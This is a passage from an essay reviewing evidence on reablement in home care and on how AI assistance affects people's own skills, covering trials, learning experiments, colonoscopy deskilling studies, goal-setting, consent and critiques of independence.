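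A deeper problem with this outcome is that a reablement service can discharge more people without making anyone more able. A reablement programme has an end date, so somebody has to decide then whether the person still needs a care worker. In ordinary home care, that question may not come up for years.

A New Zealand trial by King and colleagues (2012) looks similar. Bennett and colleagues report that 27 of the 93 people in the restorative group no longer needed home care after four months, compared with none of the 93 in the control group. Yet at seven months the groups' scores for activities such as shopping and housework were almost identical, with a difference of 0.3 points (interval −1.4 to 2.1). Some of those 27 people may have been able to manage all along, like Emily with her spoon, or some may have lost help they could have used. We can't determine which from the discharge figures.

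Other trials found smaller effects on later care. Hattori, Yoshida and colleagues (2019) tested a programme in Osaka for people with mild disability, reported in *Effects of Reablement on the Independence of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*. About 11 per cent of the reablement group and 4 per cent of the control group stopped needing care services. In a Swedish trial, the reablement group averaged 30.7 hours of home care at the last follow-up, compared with 33.5 for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

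Over two years, people in the Australian restorative group were 13 per cent less likely to be approved for a higher level of personal care, according to Cochrane. Rates of death and unplanned hospital admission hardly differed between the groups.

In a much broader review, *Community based complex interventions to sustain independence in older people*, Crocker, Ensor and colleagues (2024) examined 129 randomised trials with 74,946 participants. They broke each programme down into components, such as exercise or medication review, and used network meta-analysis, which estimates how treatments compare even when no trial has tested them head to head. They analysed most outcomes separately for people already receiving home care and people who weren't, because the two groups differ.

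For people receiving home care, the combination of training in daily activities, an individual care plan with regular reviews, and strategies for self-management comes close to a description of reablement. Adding this combination to home care might reduce a person's odds of still living at home, with estimated odds ratios of 0.63 at around six months (0.31 to 1.26) and 0.76 at around a year (0.40 to 1.45). It made little or no difference to instrumental activities at around six months.

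Both intervals comfortably include no effect, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low certainty, so the results don't show that reablement causes people to leave their homes. Crocker and colleagues say some of their low-certainty findings may be due to chance, but they don't think the unfavourable results should be dismissed. A programme might push people to take on more than they can manage, or discourage them from using services at all. A move to a care home may also be the right decision for some people, so a lower figure for living at home wouldn't necessarily be a failure.

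The most promising addition to home care was a plan based on a broad assessment, with a medication review and regular follow-up. It may improve basic activities by 0.60 standard deviations (0.32 to 0.88), again with low certainty. This combination is not defined by training in daily activities or by withdrawing help.

### Cost

The best-known cost figures come from the Australian trial. Over two years, home care and health care together cost an average of 19,888 Australian dollars per person in the restorative group and 22,757 in the control group, a saving of about 13 per cent. Cochrane graded this evidence, too, as very low certainty. The saving depends partly on how many people the service discharged, so any bias in that result would also bias the cost figures.

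The extra expense of reablement at the start may be smaller than people expect. In the small Norwegian trial, the reablement group received about 25 hours of home visits over three months and the control group about 20, a difference that was not significant. But occupational therapists and physiotherapists made 23 per cent of the visits in the reablement group and under 3 per cent in the control group, and therapists usually cost more per hour than care assistants. The Swedish programme gave each participant twice the usual contact time and produced no significant saving in later hours.

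Bennett and colleagues say reablement is already known to be cost-effective, which seems too strong. Crocker and colleagues found 22 full economic evaluations across all the programmes they studied, and only five types of programme looked promising. One of these was training in daily activities, which looked promising at around a year. Reablement may well save money in some places, but it won't if the service costs more at the start and discharges nobody early.

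### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as reablement. The American CAPABLE programme, which sends an occupational therapist, a nurse and a handyman to people's homes, fits the Delphi definition, and one of its trials is among the ten successes in the count of twenty. Högstedt and colleagues classed the same trial as activity-based, and so counted its benefits as evidence for a rival approach. They did the same with a small British trial whose title contains the word "re-ablement".

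The review also excluded programmes delivered mainly by home help staff. This makes sense in a review of therapists' work, but in many reablement services home help staff make the daily visits. Only three reablement trials were left. The review excluded the large Norwegian study because it wasn't randomised, and Tinetti's because it was published before the review's starting date of 2006. "None shown for reablement" is therefore based on only a small part of the evidence.

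The control groups also differed. Swedish controls could see the same kinds of professional as the reablement group if an assessor thought they needed to. In the small Norwegian trial, most controls got practical help, such as meals or a safety alarm, and only a handful had therapy at home. However, they had more outpatient treatment, mostly physiotherapy, and some of the same staff looked after both groups. This overlap in care would tend to shrink the difference between reablement and usual care. It is probably the best single explanation for the result of the Swedish trial, which compared a lot of rehabilitation with somewhat less.

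Self-ratings, by contrast, tend to overstate the benefit. People know whether a team has spent ten weeks helping them to shower, and they may want to please the team or to feel that the effort was worthwhile. In the large Norwegian study, a health professional was usually in the room while participants filled in their questionnaires. The small trial tried to keep its assessors from learning who was in which group, but succeeded only about 63 per cent of the time. Reablement participants had also spent weeks practising the activities they later rated. A better score for showering is a real gain if they wanted to shower, but it is little evidence of improvement in tasks they hadn't practised.

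Bias in self-ratings can't be the whole story, since the reablement group in the large Norwegian study also did better on the physical test. (The people running that test knew which care their municipality provided, so it isn't free of bias either.)

The length of follow-up matters because most people in these trials get better anyway. They enter at their worst, after a fall or an illness, and many would recover somewhat with any decent care. The COPM interview may even help the controls by making them think about what they want to do. If a trial stops at three months, a faster recovery can look like a better one. The Swedish trial followed people for only three months after the programme, which is also too short to show whether those who practised would keep their abilities longer.

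Reviewers also disagree about how certain the evidence is. Bennett and colleagues found no risk of bias in the small Norwegian trial and rated its evidence as high certainty, while Cochrane rated everything it drew from that trial and the Australian one as very low certainty. The ratings differ because some reviewers mark trials down more severely for having few participants and for participants knowing which treatment they got.

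### Packages, not kinds of help

All of these trials compare one package of care with another. Besides doing-with help, people in a reablement group may get a therapist, a grab rail, exercises and more attention. In principle, a favourable result could come entirely from something other than the doing-with help, such as the grab rail.

To isolate the effect of doing-with help, a trial would have to give both groups the same team, equipment, goals and hours, and vary only whether the worker does the task or waits for the person to do it. Avorn and Langer did something similar with jigsaw puzzles, but none of the trials here did it with a care task such as dressing. The Dutch staff-training trial comes closer than most because it tried to change how existing home care staff helped, but it too combined several changes.

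These results don't directly show whether an AI assistant should write the bookkeeper's formula or help her finish it. An assistant can't provide grab rails, and it might not set goals or have an end date. If those are the parts of reablement that work, an assistant that copies only the worker's patience would leave them out.

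## What happens to people's own skills when they use AI help

Researchers can isolate the effect of help more easily with software than with home care, where people can also receive therapy or equipment such as grab rails. They give two groups the same tasks, let only one group use an AI assistant, and then test both groups without it. If the results differ, the assistant is the likely reason.

People usually do better while they have an AI assistant. In several experiments, after the assistant was taken away, people who had used it did worse than people who never had it, but in others they did as well or better.

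A lower score can mean three things. The person may have failed to learn a new skill. For example, the bookkeeper could get through a dozen formulas with an assistant and never learn the function they all use. The person may instead have lost an old skill, which is what doctors usually mean by "deskilling". *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines it as the degradation of "previously acquired clinical competencies" when people practise less on their own. Or the person may still have the skill but give up sooner than usual, an effect that may last only ten minutes. One test can't distinguish between these, but it helps to know what people could do beforehand and how long the researchers waited before testing them.

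### Giving up on fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes, including the final test.

In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, from simple subtractions up to three-step sums. The AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign of giving up.

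The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table gives average results on the three final problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
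| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left the control group with fewer weak problem solvers.

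In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used that to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the controls a sidebar, with solutions they had already seen, and took it away at the same point. The gap in solving shrank from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.20, though it remained significant (p = 0.019). The gap in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24). The evidence that AI makes people give up therefore comes mainly from the first experiment and the reading one, where both gaps were 0.42 standard deviations. (In the reading experiment, an answer given in under five seconds also counted as a skip.)

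Extra skipping by the AI group makes up about half of the gap in solving each time, and wrong answers make up the rest. It seems more likely that the AI group lacked recent practice than that adults lost their knowledge of fractions in a quarter of an hour. The controls had just revised by doing a dozen problems themselves, and many people in the AI group hadn't.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. After an assistant has finished several problems in seconds, people may find their own pace unbearably slow. They may also have had too little chance to learn what they could do alone, which resembles the loss of confidence Bengtson described in older people. The experiments didn't test either idea.

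After the second experiment, people in the AI group said how they had used it. The 61 per cent who had mostly asked for answers went on to solve 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. It is tempting to conclude that hints are harmless. But people chose how to use the assistant, and different people probably made different choices. The 37 who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent, which is 12 points more than the controls, although both had practised with little or no AI. The assistant can't explain that gap, and it is as large as the gap between the controls and the people who asked for answers. (The groups had scored about the same on the early test, but it contained only three easy problems.)

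### The price of a hint

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied whether people could get help and how many points they lost for using it. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In the middle phase, one group had no assistant, while the other two could press a button to see where one object belonged. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

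People made 6.67 requests on average at the lower price and 3.33 at the higher one. The evidence for this difference is weaker than its size suggests. Wu and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and treated a p-value below 0.10 as significant. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.14.

Nearly everyone got better at the puzzles. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive requests and 1.32 in the group with cheap ones. (The researchers used the same lenient test to compare the group without AI and the cheap-request group.) In the final phase the three groups were about equally accurate, but the cheap-request group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI and 87 for the expensive-request group. So if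 access to an assistant slowed people down, it did so only when requests were cheap.

Wu and colleagues also looked at how people had worked. For each puzzle, they calculated the share of time a person spent before first asking for help, and called the average "solo share". They then estimated each person's skill before and after from accuracy and speed, and modelled the change like this:

change in skill = *a* + *b* × starting skill + *c* × solo share + individual variation

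The estimate for *c* was 0.125, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.002 to 0.246. An extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5 per cent better accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster solving later. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, the estimate was almost exactly zero (−0.122 to 0.124).

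This seems plausible, since two people can each ask for help three times, one after five minutes of struggle and the other straight away. But the interval for solo share only just excludes zero, and people chose how long to think before asking, so someone who enjoys puzzles might both wait longer and improve more. Solo share also partly measures whether people used the assistant at all, since 33 of the 82 who had access never did.

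How well people did with the assistant was a poor guide to how they did later. Predictions from the middle phase were too high for people who had used AI and too low for people who hadn't.

### Learning something new at school and at work

Most adults have studied fractions before, but a student or trainee is still building the skill, so they have more to lose by skipping practice.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots with nearly a thousand high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey, with four 90-minute sessions each. In each session, students practised mathematics they had already covered in class, then sat an exam without any help. During practice, everyone had their notes and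 textbook. One group also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and another had a version that teachers had helped instruct to give hints and avoid giving solutions.

Practice grades were 48 per cent higher with the plain chatbot than in the control group, and 127 per cent higher with the version that gave hints. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the controls, so if the controls averaged 50 out of 100, these students would have averaged 41.5. Students who had used the hint version did about as well as the controls.

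These students didn't choose which kind of chatbot they used, so their results are much better evidence that the form of help matters than the survey answers in the fractions experiment are. Still, the hints only prevented a loss, since exam grades didn't rise even though practice grades more than doubled. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students often copied solutions from the plain chatbot and didn't think they had learned any less.

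Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library (ready-made code that programmers build on) for running several jobs at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. After at most 35 minutes on the tasks, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

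The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the control group. (A gap of 4.15 points is 15 percentage points, not 17, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. However, everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

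The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned. The quiz didn't ask anyone to write code, so it measured how well people understood Trio more than whether they could use it.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. People who had the assistant write everything, drifted into doing so by the second task, or kept asking it to fix their code averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. People who asked only about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65 and 68 per cent respectively. People who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged highest, at 86 per cent, but there were only two of them, and again people had chosen their own approach.

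All of these tests took place within minutes of the practice. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied a much longer period using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems.

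On supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems (interval 2 to 44 per cent). If students had been getting 60 per cent of word problems right, they would now get about 53 per cent right. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

A general decline in mathematics should have affected both types of problem, so the comparison is sensible. Rismanchian and colleagues also argue that only AI use could explain a fall on supervised tests alongside a rise on unsupervised ones. That seems too strong. The rise suggests that students used AI on unsupervised tests, but the fall could have another cause, such as students becoming worse at reading long questions. The records don't show which students used AI.

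### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

A plain chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT, while the rest could use Google, Wikipedia and the library website but no AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 6.3 percentage points (0.25 standard deviations) higher.

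Nearly all the students came back about a week later for another test. The AI group was still ahead, by 3.7 points or 0.20 standard deviations, although this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. (The paper's introduction gives 0.27, which doesn't match its results section.)

Students who had used AI to learn were more likely to cheat during the tests, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for 40 per cent of the immediate gain. That would leave a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations.

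These students benefited when the ones in Turkey didn't because the tasks were different. A chatbot that explains gene editing to someone who knows nothing about it is teaching them, but one that solves an equation for someone who is supposed to be practising equations takes the practice away. Many of the college students used ChatGPT for explanations, and those who mainly did so gained 0.32 standard deviations on the first test. Those who mainly had it draft text wrote better essays that day, but the advantage was gone a week later. The students chose these uses themselves, so the comparison is only suggestive.

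Contractor and Reyes also looked for comparable randomised studies and found four, with nine estimates in total. The estimates ranged from −0.19 standard deviations, in the Turkish experiment, to 0.42. Their own immediate result was near the middle, so harm was not the typical finding.

Hints can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people doing mathematics, those who got hints written by ChatGPT had a learning gain of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who got no help. The Turkish students gained nothing on the exam from their hints, but the control group there had a textbook and notes, which made a gain harder to show.

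The content of an AI's explanation may also affect people's skills. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 people choose suitable exercise for others. Some saw an explanation that compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. These participants later made better decisions alone than those who saw only reasons for the AI's choice. This comparison doesn't establish that either kind of AI help is better than none.

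*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes two further results. Karny and colleagues (2024) found that people did better when using an assistant, with no detectable loss or gain afterwards. In a study lasting several weeks, people's accuracy before each session's AI help did not detectably improve, while their accuracy on new items right after the help fell from week to week. If they had been losing the skill itself, their accuracy before the help should have fallen too, so the decline looks more like a short-lived effect of having just used AI.

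### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence on losing an old skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025).

A study examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of those performed in the three months before the centres introduced AI software, and in 22.4 per cent of those performed in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

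This result is worrying because a missed adenoma can harm a patient, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Budzyń and colleagues compared the same centres at two different times, so a change in the season or in the mix of patients could explain some of the decline. In a trial, some centres would get the software while others waited, and such a change would affect both groups. Doctors may also have saved the software for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, which would lower detection without AI even if nobody's skill had changed. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and still found a decline, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

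Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
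| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often at the end and three found them more often, much as you would expect if the software had no lasting effect.

However, the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first had an interval of 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28 per cent to about 23. This trial wasn't randomised either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden some loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a study by Okumura and colleagues, who found no decline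 in detection without AI over three years.

Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors still knew how to recognise an adenoma, but may have been searching less carefully because they were used to the software's help.

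### How long the effects last

The timing of the unaided test limits what each study can show.

| Study | Time with AI | When people worked without it | What the result mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Under 15 minutes | Immediately | Persistence and missed practice |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes | After a short break | Learning a new skill |
| Bastani and colleagues | Part of each of four sessions | In the same session | Learning a new skill |
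| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately | Learning a new skill |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately and a week later | Learning new facts |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Up to 11 quarters, use not recorded | On later placement tests | Learning a new skill |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Up to 3 months | Between procedures with AI | Losing an old skill |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Several months | Over the following months | Losing an old skill |

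The fractions experiments were short, while reablement trials followed people for months, long enough for the benefit in the large Norwegian study to shrink. A gap between AI users and controls might also close once both groups have had some practice.

Liu and colleagues warn that small losses of skill could also build up over years of daily use. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines results from many studies of university students, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. That is slightly reassuring, but we can infer little from it about an accountant who uses an assistant every day for ten years.

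The experiments with AI give fairly good evidence that people who ask for answers while learning something can learn less, at least in the short run. If the bookkeeper is new to a function, she therefore has a reason to try the formula herself first, or at least to ask how it works. There is much weaker evidence that asking AI for formulas would erode her skills once she has written them for years. The colonoscopy studies come closest to that situation, and their results conflict.

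## Agreeing which abilities to keep and which tasks to hand over

Whether the bookkeeper should practise writing formulas depends partly on whether she wants to be able to write them. An AI assistant often has only her request to go on, whereas a reablement team uses its first visits to find out what a person can do, what they care about, and which tasks they would happily leave to someone else.

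### The first visits

Suppose an assessor sees the man recovering from pneumonia the day after he comes home. She has to take his medical history and check the flat for hazards, and he is exhausted by the time she asks about his goals. Staff in England and Wales described this problem to Chen and Beresford (2023, *Factors Impacting User Engagement in Reablement*). When time and energy run short, staff tend to choose the goals themselves.

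Some services agree goals over two visits. Beresford and Chen (2024), in *Supporting engagement with reablement*, recommend starting with general goals, such as the person doing more for themselves each day, and agreeing personal ones once they have had time to recover. Services that do this strongly favour it, although none of them has tested whether it leads to better goals.

On the second visit, the assessor asks the client to show her how he gets dressed, because he may have told her that he can't dress himself when he just can't reach his feet. The Australian Department of Health's *Introducing Reablement Techniques* recommends breaking a task into its parts and thinking about the outcome the person wants from it. Someone who can't stand for long may still be able to cook sitting down, and someone too unsteady to reach the clothes line can use a drying rack.

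She then asks what matters to him, perhaps in a COPM interview, and he chooses showering, climbing the stairs and making lunch. He leaves out dressing because he doesn't much mind who does up his buttons, as long as he is dressed. Together they turn his choices into a few goals that he can work towards and that are clear enough for him to know when he has reached them, such as making his own lunch on weekdays by the end of the month.

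Finally, they decide which tasks to cover with equipment or help from other people. He might get a rail in the shower and a device for pulling on socks, while his daughter does the heavy shopping and a worker continues to do up his buttons. Staff told Chen and Beresford that simple equipment often encourages people because it makes a task easier at once, and that waiting for it can stall their progress.

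*Exploring the experience of reablement* (Mulquiny and Oakman, 2022) combined 19 studies based on interviews with older people and their carers. Many of the older people thought nobody had negotiated goals with them, and few could remember their goals afterwards. Some may have had the conversation and forgotten it. None of the service users Chen and Beresford interviewed could recall getting written information about reablement when they were referred, though every site used leaflets. But people won't be motivated by a goal they have forgotten, whoever chose it. Beresford and Chen suggest displaying the goals in the person's home and having workers explain how each exercise relates to those goals.

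Relatives may also disagree with the goals. In one of the studies in Mulquiny and Oakman's review, a woman wanted to be able to go down her basement stairs to do the washing, but her family thought the stairs were dangerous and wanted to put a washing machine in the kitchen. Somebody had to ask her why she wanted to use the stairs, because the family's plan was better if she only wanted clean clothes but wouldn't help if she wanted to go on using her whole house.

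### Ability in a test and ability at home

The World Health Organization (WHO) classification distinguishes capacity, which is what a person can do without help, from performance, which is what they do at home with any equipment or help they have there. Emily could feed herself but was spoon-fed, so her capacity was greater than her performance. A team needs to know both, because the same difficulty at home can call for different responses.

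| Task | In a standard test | At home | What the team might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making tea | He manages | His daughter makes it | Ask whether he would like to do it |
| Getting out of the bath | He can't | He manages with a rail | Keep the rail |
| Doing up buttons | He can't | A worker does them | Practise, change the shirts or keep the help |
| Climbing stairs | He manages | He avoids them | Find out what worries him |

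A test can make someone look more able than they are. The man may be able to dress himself for a therapist at eleven in the morning after a good night, but not every day before breakfast. A test in an unfamiliar kitchen can also make him look less able than he is, because he doesn't know where anything is kept.

WHO's "performance" includes what a person does with help. If the man gets out of the bath every day with a rail, his performance is good, even though he would be stuck without it. That hardly matters if the rail is screwed to the wall, but it would matter more if he relied on a neighbour who was about to move away. To decide whether he needs the unaided ability, the team has to consider how likely he is to lose the help and what would happen if he did.

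### When to do the task for someone

Some people have done their own housework for sixty years and would like to stop. If a person understands the offer of reablement and doesn't want it, doing the tasks for them may be the right kind of help.

Others would rather spend their energy on something else. Dressing takes the man over half an hour and tires him out. If he has one good hour in the morning and a friend is coming at ten, he might sensibly let the worker dress him. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) cites research in which wheelchair users sometimes decided that a device wasn't worth the effort and preferred a carer to do the task. Counting only the tasks people do themselves would make these choices look like failures.

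A device can also make an ability unnecessary. Few people with a washing machine need to practise washing sheets by hand. The same is true of many tasks people give to software, provided the software is reliable and they can cope when it fails.

Deciding which abilities to keep is harder when someone has a progressive condition, because practice may not restore an ability, or may restore it for only a few months, though those months may still be worth having. The person might also do better to practise a replacement early, such as using an electric wheelchair before walking becomes impossible. According to *What constitutes a quality community aged care service*, some people with progressive conditions in Wilde and Glendinning's English study struggled to understand an approach built around goals, which seems reasonable if everyone around them talked about getting better.

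### Reablement with dementia

Dementia usually gets worse over time, and it can affect both a person's memory of the goals and their ability to reach them. The trial evidence is mixed.

In *Effectiveness of the Interdisciplinary Home-bAsed Reablement Programme (I-HARP) on improving functional independence*, Jeon, Simpson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 130 pairs in Sydney, each made up of a person with dementia and a family carer, to reablement or usual care. The reablement group could have up to six visits from an occupational therapist and four from a nurse, plus support for carers and changes to the home. At four months, 116 pairs remained in the trial.

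Carers rated how independently the person managed everyday activities, on a scale up to 100. Scores fell in both groups. After adjustment, the reablement group scored 3.2 points higher than the control group at four months, but the confidence interval ran from 3.3 points lower to 9.8 points higher. The only significant benefit was a reduction in hazards at home.

The result looked better among the 66 people with mild dementia, where the reablement group was ahead by 9.0 points at four months (1.2 to 16.8) and by 12.2 at a year (1.9 to 22.4). But Jeon and colleagues chose this comparison after the trial, and the carers giving the ratings knew which care the person had received.

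Another reason for caution is that if people with mild dementia gained 9 points and the whole group gained only 3, the rest must have done worse with reablement than without it. By a rough weighted average, they scored about 4 points lower than those without it at four months and about 10 lower at a year. The programme may have suited people with more advanced dementia badly, but with so few participants, chance could easily account for much of the difference between the two subgroups.

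The British GREAT trial focused on goals that people with mild to moderate dementia chose for themselves. *Implementation processes in a cognitive rehabilitation intervention for people with dementia* describes ten home visits over three months, followed by four more over the next six months. Practitioners helped people learn or relearn what they needed, and used memory aids and changes to the home. *Current trends in psychotherapies and psychosocial interventions for people with dementia* reports the results for 474 participants. Those who had the visits rated their progress towards their goals higher than those who did not, at both three and nine months. The gains were in the goals they had worked on, and the groups did not differ on the secondary outcomes.

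The choice of goal is therefore very important. If practising how to use a phone improves little else, three months of practice is worthwhile only if the person wants to make calls. A review of this kind of therapy in mild dementia, *The efficacy of cognitive stimulation, cognitive training, and cognitive rehabilitation*, found better function across four studies (0.52 standard deviations, interval 0.04 to 1.00), but no clear difference in quality of life. Results varied widely between the studies, and the reviewers rated the evidence on function as low certainty.

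Sometimes the plan doesn't fit the person. *Implementing reablement for community dwelling people with dementia* describes a woman, NL, who kept her new equipment in a cupboard so that the house would look neat, and then forgot about it. Her physiotherapist tried visual reminders, but she didn't like things hanging on the wall or the fridge. NL complained of isolation and was excited to have someone to talk to.

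### Why people decline, and how consent works

Many people expect something else. One person in Mulquiny and Oakman's review had understood only that a carer would come to help with washing and dressing. Someone who expects that may reasonably think a worker who stands back and watches isn't doing her job.

Others think they are too old for goals, or doubt that they will improve. Some people in Wilde and Glendinning's study refused reablement because it didn't fit their cultural preferences. Staff told Chen and Beresford that families sometimes opposed reablement because they feared their relative would fall, and occasionally because they would lose carer payments if the relative became more independent.

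The explanations about families come from staff. Chen and Beresford spoke to 78 staff but analysed interviews with only 11 service users, all recently discharged or about to be. These users were unlikely to include people who had refused reablement at the outset. Staff may also be too ready to blame a refusal on misunderstanding when the person understands what is offered and would rather have a carer.

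A refusal may not last. Staff described some people who resisted at first but later took part, and others who started well but then stopped. Older Norwegians interviewed for *Promoting Participation in Daily Activities Through Reablement* changed their minds during the programme about what they could achieve. This is a good reason to ask again after a week or two, but asking every morning until someone gives in would be pressure.

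In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires staff to assume that an adult can make a decision unless there is evidence otherwise. ("Capacity" in this law means the ability to decide, not the ability to do a task, as WHO uses the word.) A person lacks capacity if a problem with the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, retaining it long enough to decide, weighing it up, or communicating a choice. An unwise choice alone doesn't show that someone lacks capacity. A person who has capacity can refuse reablement. When a person lacks it, staff must act in their best interests, taking account of their past and present wishes.

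People have the right to refuse reablement but can still be under pressure to accept it. Reablement is free for up to six weeks in the UK, while long-term home care in England is means-tested. Official guidance also allows a council to pause its assessment of someone's long-term needs to see what reablement achieves. Someone might therefore agree to reablement mainly to avoid a delay and a bill.

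Australia requires reablement across its community aged care. Its Aged Care Act 2024 also gives people a right to make their own choices, including ones that involve personal risk. On that principle, the woman with the basement stairs could decide to keep using them even if her family's fears were justified.

### The case against prizing independence

A reablement service can help someone wash alone but leave them lonelier. In Mulquiny and Oakman's review, people who remembered their goals mostly described everyday tasks, and many thought the service defined independence too narrowly, as managing without home support. The worker's visit may have been the best part of their day. Beresford and Chen report that some people stop engaging because they expect to lose the worker's company once they improve.

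Beresford and Chen recommend including social goals and connecting people with friends or local groups before the visits end. This answers part of the objection, since the definition of reablement doesn't limit it to washing and dressing. It works only if there is a group to join and a way to get there. For some people, a regular visit may be a better use of the money, even if its official purpose is help with a shower they could manage alone.

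Rest is harder to write into a reablement plan because a goal of doing less would look odd on the form, even though a tired person of 90 may want that.

A related suspicion is that governments promote autonomy because they want to spend less on care. Clotworthy and colleagues found that few countries had run programmes that adequately promote older people's own goals. Some people in Mulquiny and Oakman's review thought their goals reflected what governments and services wanted. Norwegian managers quoted in *A qualitative study on promoting reablement among older people living at home* acknowledged that doing things for older people was not sustainable.

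Reablement can be good for people even when it is meant to save money. Public services have limited budgets, so an hour spent dressing someone who would rather dress himself is unavailable to someone who can't. But saving money and serving the person can conflict. Suppose a woman starts going to a café twice a week but still has a worker wash her every morning. She may have got everything she wanted, so if the service counts her as a failure because she still needs visits, its critics have a point. Heaton (2025), in *Reablement of older people living with frailty*, describes calls to shift the emphasis from physical function and savings to people's own goals and more inclusive communities.

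Disabled activists and scholars make a deeper criticism, arguing that nobody is truly independent, since even a person who travels alone in a powered wheelchair relies on paved roads, electricity and someone to repair the chair. Relying on other people can also be a good way to live, and insisting on self-sufficiency can leave disabled people isolated.

Jang and colleagues developed this argument from 90 papers on technology and disabled people's social lives. They found that researchers often used "autonomy" to mean doing things alone, and they argue it should mean acting according to one's own values. They propose replacing the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" On this view, a person who directs an assistant to dress her may have more control than one who dresses alone because nobody will help.

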